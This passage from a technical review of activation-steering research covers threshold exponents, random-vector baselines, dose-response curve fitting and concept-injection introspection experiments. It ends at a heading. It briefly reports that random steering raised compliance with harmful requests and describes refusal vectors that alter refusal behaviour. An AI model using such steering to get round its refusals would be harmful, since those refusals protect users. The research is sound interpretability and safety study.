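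If the exponent reflects something special about contrastive directions, it should fall as the directions become less accurate. For 40 pairs, the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive direction towards a random direction at right angles to it. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. A few odd pairs are unlikely to explain this result, and so is the fitting procedure, since it gave the expected exponent for random directions. Rotating contrastive directions towards random-difference ones would be a more demanding test, because the directions would keep more of the spread of real activations throughout.

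### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested their method on a toy network whose features they knew. The network removes noise from inputs in which two features are active. It has 1,024 hidden units and four, eight or sixteen times as many features. Each hidden unit applies tanh³, which suppresses small interference much more than large signals. For example, it turns an input of 0.1 into about 0.001.

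In the toy model, true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and the exponent fell towards 2 as the researchers turned these directions towards random ones. At a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent was 2.3 to 2.6. The exponents near 2.3 in language models could therefore come from directions that are roughly, but not exactly, aligned with real features. This is a possible explanation rather than a measured result, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim place little weight on the toy model's exact values.

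Random directions can also mimic a threshold in the toy network, even though it has error correction by design. In the version with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at perturbation lengths of 4.1 to 4.3 for single features, 4.7 for an even mixture of two, and 5.9 for isotropic random directions, which is roughly 40% higher than for single features.

### How far to trust the exponent

The effect is small. An even mixture of contrastive directions needs only about 6% more push at the mean exponent and 5% at the median. The measured boundary points typically lie up to 2% away from the fitted curve, so a single pair provides limited evidence, especially for SAE and MELBO directions. The averages are more convincing because they combine hundreds of pairs. (The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling directions and not pairs, which is appropriate because each direction appears in many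 pairs.)

A network without separate cut-offs can also produce a bulge for an individual pair. Suppose the later layers respond linearly, and two equally potent pushes have effects 96° apart, instead of 90°, at the late layer. The effects then partly cancel, and an even mixture must go about 6% further, as if the exponent were 2.4. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used only mixtures between the positive ends of each pair, where this cancellation looks the same as a high exponent. Reversing one direction would distinguish the two explanations. The mixture would then break the plateau about 5% sooner if the effects merely cancel, but would still need a larger push if the directions are privileged. Chance cancellations should average out over many pairs, as they apparently do for the controls, so cancellation could explain the contrastive mean only if it were systematic.

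The random-difference control is also imperfect, because its pairs lack a shared concept and also match less closely than contrastive pairs do. "He ran home" and "She ran home" differ in one respect, while two random passages differ in almost everything. A better control might average pairs that each differ by one word, with a different kind of change in every pair.

Even if the bulge is real, something other than error correction for individual features could explain it. Finlayson and colleagues describe activation space as a set of basins separated by barriers. Suppose an activation sits at the centre of one basin, and the centres of two neighbouring basins lie at distance 2 from it, in directions at right angles. If the network sends each activation to the nearest centre, the boundaries are flat walls at distance 1, and a perturbation that mixes the two directions evenly first reaches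 a wall at distance 1.41. The boundary is then a square, even though the network only sorts activations into regions and does not correct individual features. Blurred walls would give a lower exponent, still above 2.

Finlayson and colleagues found some evidence that meaningful directions lead to particular basins. When they turned activations in Llama along the direction from English to Chinese, the curve typically had a second stretch of slow change beyond the barrier, where the model's most likely tokens were Chinese. They then chose a steering strength for each token that placed the activation in this second basin. On web text, the model produced Chinese tokens 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The region beyond a threshold may therefore be more informative about a direction than the threshold itself.

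In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the largest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient. A high exponent for a joy vector would be evidence that the network treats it differently from a random direction, but a separate test of the model's behaviour would be needed to connect it with joy.

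## Behavioural steering compared with random vectors

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured what steered models write or answer, using random vectors as a baseline. Steering vectors nearly always did better. But random vectors sometimes had an effect too, and how well they did depended partly on how the researchers scaled and tuned them.

### Random vectors of equal length

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) built a steering vector for analogies by contrasting prompts that ask for an analogy with prompts that ask for a literal explanation. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on the quality of the analogy, on fluency, and on whether it addressed the question. Xu combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, so a low score on any one pulls the combined score down. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the combined score over 300 test prompts rose from 3.22 without steering to 3.94 at strength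 1. Random vectors of the same length left it near 3.22 at every strength from 0 to 2.

The random vectors also did less damage. From strength 1.5 upwards, the analogy vector lowered all three scores, while random vectors at strength 2 had no visible effect. This fits the evidence from inside models that isotropic directions are unusually weak. But the random curve was still flat where the sweep ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether random vectors at higher strengths would also produce a threshold.

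Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a broader comparison, with four models and seven behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. Each question had two possible answers, and Raj measured the probability of the one that matched the behaviour. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on another. The gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. The steering vectors also did substantially better than three kinds of control: random vectors of equal length, vectors built with shuffled labels, and vectors that changed unrelated outputs by the same KL divergence. This is good evidence that the direction matters at the chosen strength, but it is little evidence about thresholds, because the controls were run only at that strength.

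### Scale and tuning in multilingual steering

Kirtane and Huang (2026) found a smaller gap in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*. They gave models worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. Their language vectors are average differences between activations on parallel texts in the two languages. On MGSM, a set of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 61.01% of questions correctly without steering and 65.87% with the vector for the question's language. Random vectors of the same length averaged 62.43% over three draws.

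Vectors for the wrong language were another control. The vector for the most similar language gave 63.59%, and the vector for the most distant language gave 62.10%, slightly below the random vectors. Distant-language vectors come from real activations, so resemblance to real activations doesn't explain the gain.

Kirtane and Huang attribute 1.4 of the 4.9 points gained to random perturbation. Some of those 1.4 points could be chance. Judging from the scores, there were 84 test questions per language, so 1.4 points is about 14 answers out of 1,008.

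Tuning may also have helped the random vectors. For each language, the researchers searched 96 combinations of layer, strength and token position, kept the one that did best on separate validation questions, and used the unsteered model if none improved on it. Random vectors went through the same selection, so the comparison is fair, but it shows how each direction performs at its best available setting rather than how each affects the model at the same strength.

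For XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers instead scaled the random vectors to length one, regardless of the language vector's length.

| Test and model | Length of random vector | Unsteered | Random | Language vector | Random vectors' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, Llama-3.1-8B | Same as language vector | 61.01 | 62.43 | 65.87 | 29% |
| XNLI, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 61.38 | 63.37 | 64.31 | 68% |
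| XNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 74.81 | 75.32 | 75.51 | 73% |
| XNLI, Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 72.73 | 73.37 | 74.66 | 33% |

Random vectors seem to do much better on XNLI with two of the three models, but the scaling makes this hard to interpret. For example, at strength 3, a language vector of length 4 moves the activation by 12, while a random vector of length 1 moves it by only 3. The random vector might then do badly because it moves the activation too little, or do well because a larger change would have damaged the output. The XNLI gaps of 0.19 to 1.29 points therefore mix the effects of the perturbation's direction and size, and only the MGSM comparison separates them.

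### Random vectors with effects of their own

In some experiments, random perturbations produced part of the target behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested a vector that makes models backtrack, which means stopping to reconsider an earlier step, and measured the fraction of output words that were "Wait". Gaussian noise also raised this fraction, and the text seemed to stay coherent, with more backtracking, but the backtracking vector had a significantly larger effect. The noise may introduce mistakes that the model then goes back to correct. If so, backtracking is partly a general reaction to disturbance, which makes a random vector a particularly important control.

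According to *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering models in random directions has also raised their rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

Very strong perturbations can change many of a model's decisions, regardless of the perturbation's direction. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, at strengths where the response had saturated, a vector in a meaningful direction reversed the model's choice in 78–99% of cases, compared with 10–30% for a random vector of the same length.

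A single random direction can be a misleading baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from story events labelled "social", and used one random direction as a control. At strength 16, the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with no steering, steering towards social events raised their share by about 17 points and steering away lowered it by about 24, so steering away looked more effective. Compared with the random direction, the changes were about +24 and −18, so steering towards looked more effective. Both worked in the intended direction against either baseline.

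Averaging over several random directions can also be misleading. *GEMS* (2026) measured how often steering raised the probability of a chosen group of words, over 50 trials in each condition. Vectors built for the purpose raised it in about 77% of trials. Random vectors averaged about 48%, which alone would suggest no effect, but individual conditions ranged from 10% to 76%.

The effects of random vectors should average near zero when the pushes are small. Reversing a vector then roughly reverses its effect on the output, and a random draw is as likely to give **v** as −**v**, so the effects cancel in the average even if each one is large. A better test is how often a single random direction does as well as the steering vector, which requires making many draws and reporting their spread.

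### The four-parameter logistic curve

Comparisons at one dose can show that a steering vector has a larger effect, but not that it has a lower threshold. To compare thresholds, researchers can fit a logistic curve to each direction's responses. The curve's four parameters are its starting level, final level, steepness and midpoint, the EC50. Pharmacologists use the EC50 to measure potency, or how small a dose is enough, and the final level to measure efficacy, or how large the effect can get.

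A random vector can have the same EC50 as a steering vector without matching its effect. Suppose a steering vector raises the rate of some behaviour from 0% to 90%, a random vector raises it from 0% to 10%, and both curves have their midpoint at dose 20. Both vectors then have an EC50 of 20, but at that dose the steering vector produces the behaviour 45% of the time and the random vector 5%. If the analyst instead defines the threshold as the dose at which the rate reaches 20%, the random vector has no threshold.

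The fit also needs doses on both sides of the midpoint. Well below it, a curve that starts at zero and rises to a final level *A* is approximately

*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* exp(β(*x* − *x*₀))

where β is the steepness and *x*₀ the EC50. Doubling *A* and raising *x*₀ by (ln 2)/β leaves this expression unchanged. An experiment that stops too early therefore cannot distinguish a weak effect with a low threshold from a strong effect with a higher one. Random vectors are especially prone to this problem, because their curves are often still flat at the largest dose tested.

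In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, independent researcher Pinto (2026) fitted curves of this kind to responses in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model uses tools to work through a task. Pinto required at least five doses that covered a fourfold range and included the midpoint. The main measure was the difference between the two EC50s, which shows whether the same behaviour needs a larger or smaller push in the agent setting.

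Pinto used random vectors to set an upper limit on which doses to trust. At each dose, Pinto measured how much the steering vector's effect differed between chat and agent settings, and did the same for at least five random vectors of equal length. The steering vector's difference rises to a peak, then shrinks as high doses overwhelm both settings. The limit is the first dose past the peak at which this difference no longer exceeds that of the random vectors. A comparison counts only if both EC50s lie below this limit.

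### False thresholds from incoherent output

In one of Pinto's cases, the measured effect disappeared above the limit and the model stopped producing usable text. The vector was meant to make OLMo-2-7B refuse requests. In the agent setting, its effect climbed to 0.995 at dose 30, then dropped to −0.005 at dose 43. About 23% of outputs were coherent at dose 30, but only 2 of 200 were coherent at dose 43.

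The fit mainly captured this drop, giving a curve that falls from 0.73 to zero with its midpoint at 37.1. The midpoint in chat was 16.7, so the fitted shift was +20.4, which suggests that the agent setting needs a much larger push. Comparing the doses at which the two responses cross 0.5 instead gives a shift of −3.6, in the opposite direction.

The weighting made the problem worse. The procedure gave more weight to doses whose responses had smaller estimated errors. Dose 43 produced only two coherent outputs, too few to estimate the error, so the procedure substituted the smallest allowed value and gave the least reliable dose the most weight. Pinto excluded the case and did not accept −3.6 as a corrected value, because the collapse leaves the shift undetermined.

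Discarding broken outputs does not fully solve the problem, because the remaining outputs may differ from the discarded ones. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) steered models towards gratitude or a feeling of lacking control. The responses changed steadily with dose, but at the strongest dose the researchers could extract an answer from only 72% of outputs for gratitude and 77% for lack of control. If 72 of 100 outputs are usable and 60% of those show a behaviour, for example, the rate over all 100 could be anywhere from 43% to 71%. A curve based only on usable outputs can therefore level off or keep rising because of which outputs are missing.

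Incoherence also affects the shape of the dose-response curves. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the effects of the vectors for autonomy and deference grew with dose up to a sharp cliff. The vector for eagerness to use tools worsened performance at intermediate doses, and at high doses the model settled into a different stable behaviour. Vectors for persistence and risk calibration suppressed the model's habit of asking the user but did not replace it with another action. This last pattern is the easiest for a random vector to mimic, since general damage can also suppress a habit.

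The same study concludes that coherence depends on the direction of a push as well as its size. Its example is weak evidence for this, because the deference vector that caused a collapse at strength 3 was 2.7 times as long as the autonomy vector that did not. Xu's comparison is better evidence, because the random vectors had the same length as the analogy vector.

### Units of dose

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, show how vector length can distort a comparison of thresholds. They built several refusal vectors from different datasets and recorded the flip dose, the smallest dose at which a prompt's response switches to the target behaviour. When they scaled every vector to length one, the vectors had similar median flip doses.

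The results looked different when strength was measured in multiples of each original vector, because the vectors' lengths ranged from 2.8 to 5.9 in Tülu-3-8B. A push of length 4 is 1.44 times the shortest vector but 0.68 times the longest. On a set of harmless prompts, the flip doses in these units ranged from 0.69 to 2.46. Longer vectors seemed to have lower thresholds largely because each unit of strength was a bigger push. A random vector of length one would look far less potent than any of them on the same axis, even if it had the same effect per unit of length.

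The problem also affects comparisons between models. Xu found that the analogy vector's effect peaked at strength 1 in Gemma-2 models but was still rising at strength 2 in Qwen-2.5 models. Xu suggested that the Qwen models have a flatter region around the analogy direction, but the perturbations may have been effectively smaller for those models. At the best layer, steering produced KL divergences of 0.004 to 0.069 in the Qwen models and 0.086 to 0.100 in the Gemma models.

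Ratios can remove part of the distortion. In Pinto's data, moving from chat to the agent setting lowered the EC50 for inducing refusal by 886 in Gemma-3-12B and by 12.4 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the agent EC50 was a similar fraction of the chat EC50 in both models, 62% in Gemma and 63% in Qwen. Likewise, the ratio of a steering vector's EC50 to a random vector's EC50 in the same model is easier to interpret than the difference, provided that both vectors have the same length.

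Raj divides the length of the push by the average activation length at that layer to account for differences between layers and models. This makes doses more comparable but not fully equivalent. When Pinto applied a similar correction, the ratio of the largest chat EC50 to the smallest fell from 479 to about 22.

### Specific outcomes and what causes them

If a steering vector reliably produces good analogies at a dose where random vectors of the same length do nothing, its direction matters for that outcome. Xu's experiment supports this conclusion, and Raj's supports it for a wider range of behaviours at fixed strengths. Neither shows that the model has a cut-off for the concept. The softmax can turn a steady change in the logits into an S-shaped behavioural curve, and a direction that changes the relevant logits faster will have a lower EC50 even if nothing in the network switches on.

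Beating random vectors also doesn't show that a steering vector works through the intended concept. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to every logic problem and so failed all those whose answer was "contradiction". A steering vector raised its accuracy on the failed problems to 100% by pushing it to answer "contradiction". The vector did the same on problems the model already solved, where accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. On three other benchmarks, simply raising the score of that label had the same effect as the vector.

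A random vector would rarely favour one label so strongly, so this steering vector would probably pass a random-vector control. Changing the answer format is a better test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer codes and about zero with the codes reversed. The first figure varied only between 4.84 and 5.06 depending on the choice of random vector. One explanation is that the steering vectors favoured an answer code as well as a meaning, and these two effects opposed each other when the codes were reversed.

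Random controls are needed to rule out more alternative explanations when the model has to change only one word, such as its yes-or-no answer when asked whether something has disturbed its activations.

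## Experiments in which models report a perturbation

Some researchers perturb a model's activations and then ask the model whether it detects anything. The answer is usually no for weak perturbations and sometimes yes for stronger ones, which suggests a detector with a threshold. Random vectors can also lead to a yes, but in one set of models they had to be stronger than meaningful vectors, and in several others they had almost no effect at the strengths tested. In one open model, researchers have traced the answers to a circuit that has a real threshold and that perturbations in many directions can trigger.

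### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced this method, known as concept injection, using Anthropic's Claude models. To build a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer from just before this question until the end of the reply. Control trials used the same prompt without a vector.

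Each reply shows whether the model claims to have found an injected thought (detection) and whether it gives the right concept (naming). Naming is unsurprising, because a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has detected anything. Detection is harder to explain, because a bread vector has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey counted only replies that claimed detection before mentioning the concept, because a model that wrote about bread first could have inferred the injection from its own text.

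Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 both detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when it was injected at strength 2 in the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Strength 4 worked about as well. Opus 4.1 claimed no injections in 100 control trials.

A bread vector might favour "yes" simply because a "yes" leads to a sentence about bread. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so that a "no" could also lead to a sentence about bread. The detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

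### Random and reversed vectors in Claude

Random vectors also led the model to report an injection, but only when their length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, which is two to four times the strength that works best for concept vectors, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Random directions therefore cross a threshold in this experiment, but at a higher strength and less often than concept vectors. Chance is unlikely to explain the nine reports, because the control trials produced none, and a gap this large would occur about three times in 1,000 if the two conditions had the same underlying rate.

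The 20% figure counts trials in which the model both detected a concept vector and named the concept correctly, while the 9% figure counts detection alone, because a random vector has no correct name. The model must have detected concept vectors at least 20% of the time, so the comparison probably understates the gap. Lindsey also tested only a few strengths, enough to show that random vectors need a larger dose but too few to estimate an EC50 for either kind of vector.

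Reversed concept vectors were more effective than random vectors at producing reports, and at strength 4 they did so about as often as the original concept vectors. A detector tuned to one direction would miss the reversed vectors, and one that responds only to the size of a perturbation would react equally to random vectors of the same length.

The results are consistent with models being sensitive to perturbations in both directions along certain axes and less sensitive to other perturbations. Part of the gap between concept vectors and random ones could also come from the baseline problem in the sparse-autoencoder dispute, since random vectors may not have the same spread as real activations.

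When random or reversed vectors did produce a report, the concepts the model named, such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made up the names but thinks the detection may still be genuine.

### A general push towards yes

An injected vector could make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same concept vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The share of yes answers did not rise.

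*Detecting the Disturbance* reports the opposite result in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers injected a vector at the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They recorded the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", which was −3.96 without an injection. The strongest injection at the first layer increased this difference so consistently that, after the researchers corrected for the model's initial preference for "no", the model seemed to detect 97.3% of injections.

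They then repeated the injections with factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With the same injection, the logit difference rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average, so the apparent detection was entirely a general shift in the logit difference. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) repeats the comparison with the same model, layers and strengths. It also concludes that yes-or-no detection is confounded in small models, but notes that larger models may not have this problem.

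The two groups used different readouts, which could explain part of the disagreement. In the Llama experiment, the logit difference between "yes" and "no" rises by 3.19 but only reaches −0.77, so "yes" is still less than half as likely as "no". A readout that recorded only the more likely answer would have missed this shift. Because of the softmax, equal shifts in the logit difference can also produce very different changes in probability. A rise of 3.2 takes the probability of "yes" to 91% if it starts at 30%, but to only 0.25% if it starts at 0.01%.

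Lindsey's control therefore rules out only a general shift large enough to change the answers to easy questions. Suppose the model initially says yes to the detection question 3% of the time, which is compatible with no false reports in 100 trials. A general shift of about 2.1 logits toward yes would raise that to 20%. The same shift would raise the rate of yes answers to a factual question from 0.01% to 0.08%, which nobody would notice in sampled answers. Comparing logits instead of answers would be a stronger control, though this calculation does not show that Claude's reports come from a general shift.

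### Tasks without a yes-or-no answer

*Detecting the Disturbance* also used a localisation task, because a general bias towards answering yes cannot help a model choose between ten sentences. The researchers injected a vector at one of the ten and asked the model for that sentence's number. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the more strongly perturbed one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities depended on injecting at an early layer, with localisation falling to chance for injections after layer 8 and the strength comparison at chance from layer 15.

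*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested random directions in a similar task. The prompt lists ten candidate tokens, and the model must give the number of the perturbed token or answer "none". The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors, then injected 600 random directions of the same length at each of the ten positions in 30 prompts, for 180,000 trials per model.

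| Model | Concept vectors located correctly | Random vectors located correctly | Random vectors: model names any position | No injection: model names any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

There is no sign that random directions even made the models more likely to report a change. The last column is imprecise because it comes from only 30 prompts per model, so the Qwen figure represents a single false report.

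The comparison favours the concept vectors because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that models located best, out of several thousand words, but did not screen the random directions. Screening would have made no difference in Gemma, where almost no random trial succeeded. In Qwen, random directions averaged 0.84%, so fewer than 2% of them could have matched the concepts' average. The upper limit for Llama is just under 10%. A small minority of random directions could therefore be effective in Qwen and Llama.

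The study concludes that the models have no generic anomaly detector. This conclusion is sound for the strengths tested, three to six times the length of the original activation. But the random control used only one strength per model, so it cannot show whether a longer random vector would cross a threshold, as one did in Claude.

### Noise in a Qwen model

In Lindsey's experiment, the vector was still present while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first turn of a conversation and asked it about an injection after the steering had stopped. The text of the first turn was fixed, so the model could not infer anything about the injection from its own words. Any effect had to come from the stored results of earlier computation, which the model accesses through attention when it processes later tokens.

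With the default prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then replaced each concept vector with Gaussian noise of the same length at every steered layer. Over 16 combinations of prompt and document, noise raised the probability of yes by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The exception was a prompt that asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, after a poetic text about salience, where noise raised the probability by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1.

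This is good evidence that a vector's length does not explain most of the effect, but the exception shows that noise can have an effect too. A shift of about 0.44 in the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 60.9%, but it raises a probability of 0.2% to only 0.3%, which is as much as concept vectors achieved with the default prompt. Because of this readout problem, noise could have similar effects on the logits in other conditions without visibly changing the probabilities. Individual random vectors could also have opposite effects that cancel out in the averages.

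The unrelated-question control gave mixed results in this model. Injection changed the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but it changed the answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, these answers changed more than the answer to the detection question. With the explanatory document, the answer to the detection question changed by 39.1 points, more than the answer to any control question. In weaker conditions, part of the effect may arise because disturbance generally shifts uncertain answers.

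### Detection without correct naming

Even when detection is genuine, it need not involve the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection reached 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama at the best layers, while correct naming peaked at 13.9% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed an injection in the control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. (The detection rates exclude incoherent replies, which become more common at high strengths.)

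When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. The wrong guesses were usually common, concrete words with little relation to the injected concept, though they should resemble it if the models had partial access to it.

Lederman and Mahowald also put the concept word in the model's earlier reply, for example "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4, and naming rose more than detection at every layer in both models. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then work out what it is by other means, including the ordinary effect of steering on the next word.

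If detection ignored content completely, random vectors, which have no content to name, should trigger it as easily as concept vectors. The noise controls in other models suggest that they do not. A detector can respond to many concepts without distinguishing between them and still be more sensitive to those concepts than to random directions.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined detection in open models by comparing injections with text manipulations, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not directly change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both detected real injections above chance, but they also often classified the text manipulations as injections. When the researchers added "text manipulation" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

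Singh and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to a general sensitivity to irregularity. They point out that even a rule that reports tampering whenever an activation exceeds a certain length could detect interventions reliably. But that rule fits the random controls poorly, since it would also respond to random vectors of the same length. A more plausible detector would respond to meaningful content that doesn't belong in the context, whether it comes from a vector or a strange prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues object separately that prompts also change activations, so a model could detect the change but misidentify its source.

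### Why the experiments disagree

The models differ in size and training. The clearest general shift towards yes comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, while Lindsey and Lederman and Mahowald used much larger ones and found no such shift on simple factual questions. Size is not the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained 88.6% accuracy from the same model with a different prompt. (This accuracy averages correct answers with and without an injection, so 50% is chance.)

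Prompts can even change the direction of an effect. The document that improved detection in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because Llama claimed an injection in 97% of control trials with the document in its prompt. When the question was vague, a document of meaningless filler text worked better than the explanatory document. A random-vector control run with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about results with a different prompt.

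The choice of unrelated question also matters. Lederman and Mahowald used questions that resembled the injection prompt more closely than ordinary factual questions do. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. At a layer where these two rates differed more clearly, in 29% of trials it still reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it answered yes to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real detection question more often than that, so these controls explain only part of the effect at that layer.

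Sampled answers can also miss information that the model has. The logit lens applies the final output matrix to activations at earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it showed the probability of yes approaching 100% around layers 58 to 62 after an injection, then dropping sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in replies that denied any injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of yes to no was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials.

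*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found the clearest difference between what models report and what a classifier can detect in their activations. Ferrara altered residual-stream activations, attention heads or SAE features in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and compared their answers with those from sham trials in which nothing changed. The answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC is the chance that a real intervention gets a higher detection score than a sham, counting ties as half. Yet a linear classifier applied to the activations identified interventions with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another.

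In Qwen2.5-7B, the yes-or-no answer was the same in every trial that Ferrara could score, but the model's stated confidence distinguished interventions from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. A flat curve of yes answers can therefore reflect how the model reports a perturbation rather than how strongly the perturbation affects it. Likewise, random vectors that produce no reports may still have changed the activations that a detector reads.

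### The gate circuit in Gemma 3 27B

The behavioural experiments don't show how an injected vector leads a model to report it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, using Gemma 3 27B. They injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. At strength 4, the model detected about 39% of injections and reported none in control trials. The detection rate varied by concept, from 97% for trees to 0% for monuments.

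To find the components involved, they replaced the output of one block at a time with its average output from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP block at layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing the outputs of attention blocks had little effect.

The researchers then used transcoders to divide the MLP computation into features. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP block using many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers selected the 200 features that most strongly favoured "no" over "yes" in the output and called them gate features. Many of these are normally active in or just before negative answers.

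The leading gate feature has an inverted-V response. It is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, both along the concept vector and in the opposite direction. When its activity is high, the model tends to answer "no". Once the activity of the gate features is low enough, the model can answer "yes".

A single feature that takes its input directly from the activation cannot produce this shape, because if a push along **v** lowers that input, a push along −**v** raises it. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for features between the perturbation and the gates. They found a large population of features, which they call evidence carriers, that suppress the gates and become steadily more active as the dose increases along particular directions. Different concepts activate different carriers, which all act on the same gates.

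A simplified formula shows how this creates an inverted V:

gate activity = max(0, *g*₀ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ)

Here *g*₀ is the gate's activity without an injection, *c*ᵢ is the activity of carrier *i*, and *w*ᵢ is how strongly it suppresses the gate. Suppose *g*₀ is 10. One group of carriers responds to **v** and another to −**v**, and either group lowers the gate by 2 for each unit of dose. The gate's activity is 10 at dose 0, 4 at a dose of 3 in either direction, and 0 from dose 5. If the model answers no whenever the gate is above 4, the answer changes at dose 3 on both sides. The carriers respond gradually, but together with the gate they create a threshold. (The numbers are invented, and the real circuit has many gates.)

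Macar and colleagues tested the gates by changing their activity directly. In trials with an injection, they returned the gate features to their no-injection levels. In trials without one, they set the features to their levels during an injection.

| Intervention | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Injection present, gates returned to normal levels | 39.5% detection | 10.1% detection |
| No injection, gates set to injection levels | 0% detection | up to 25.1% detection |
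| Injection present, reply forced to begin with a yes, gates returned to normal levels | 57.7% correct naming | 46.2% correct naming |

The gates are therefore a major cause of detection, but not the only one. Some detection remains when the gates are reset to normal levels, and setting them to injection levels does not fully reproduce the effect of an injection. Correct naming depends much less on the gates, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detection and naming.

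The researchers selected the gates for their influence on yes and no, so some effect on the answer is unsurprising. Selection does not guarantee an effect, though, because the 200 features that most strongly favoured yes came from the same kind of search, and returning them to normal made no meaningful difference to detection.

Macar and colleagues also found evidence for the link from carriers to gates. At strength 4, returning all the carriers to their normal levels raised the leading gate's activity from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and changing only the top-ranked ones had a small effect on detection. Some carriers respond to a specific subject, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and others respond to general features of text, such as interjections.

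The base model, Gemma before it was trained as an assistant, did not distinguish injections from control trials. It reported an injection in 42.3% of controls and in 39.5–41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4. The leading gate's inverted V was also much weaker in the base model. Both versions have the same architecture, so normalisation and the softmax alone cannot explain the circuit.

Tests on versions of OLMo-3.1-32B released from successive stages of training narrow down when the ability to detect perturbations appears. The version trained to imitate example answers made many false reports. The first version that both detected perturbations and made almost no false reports came later, after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

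### One threshold, many directions

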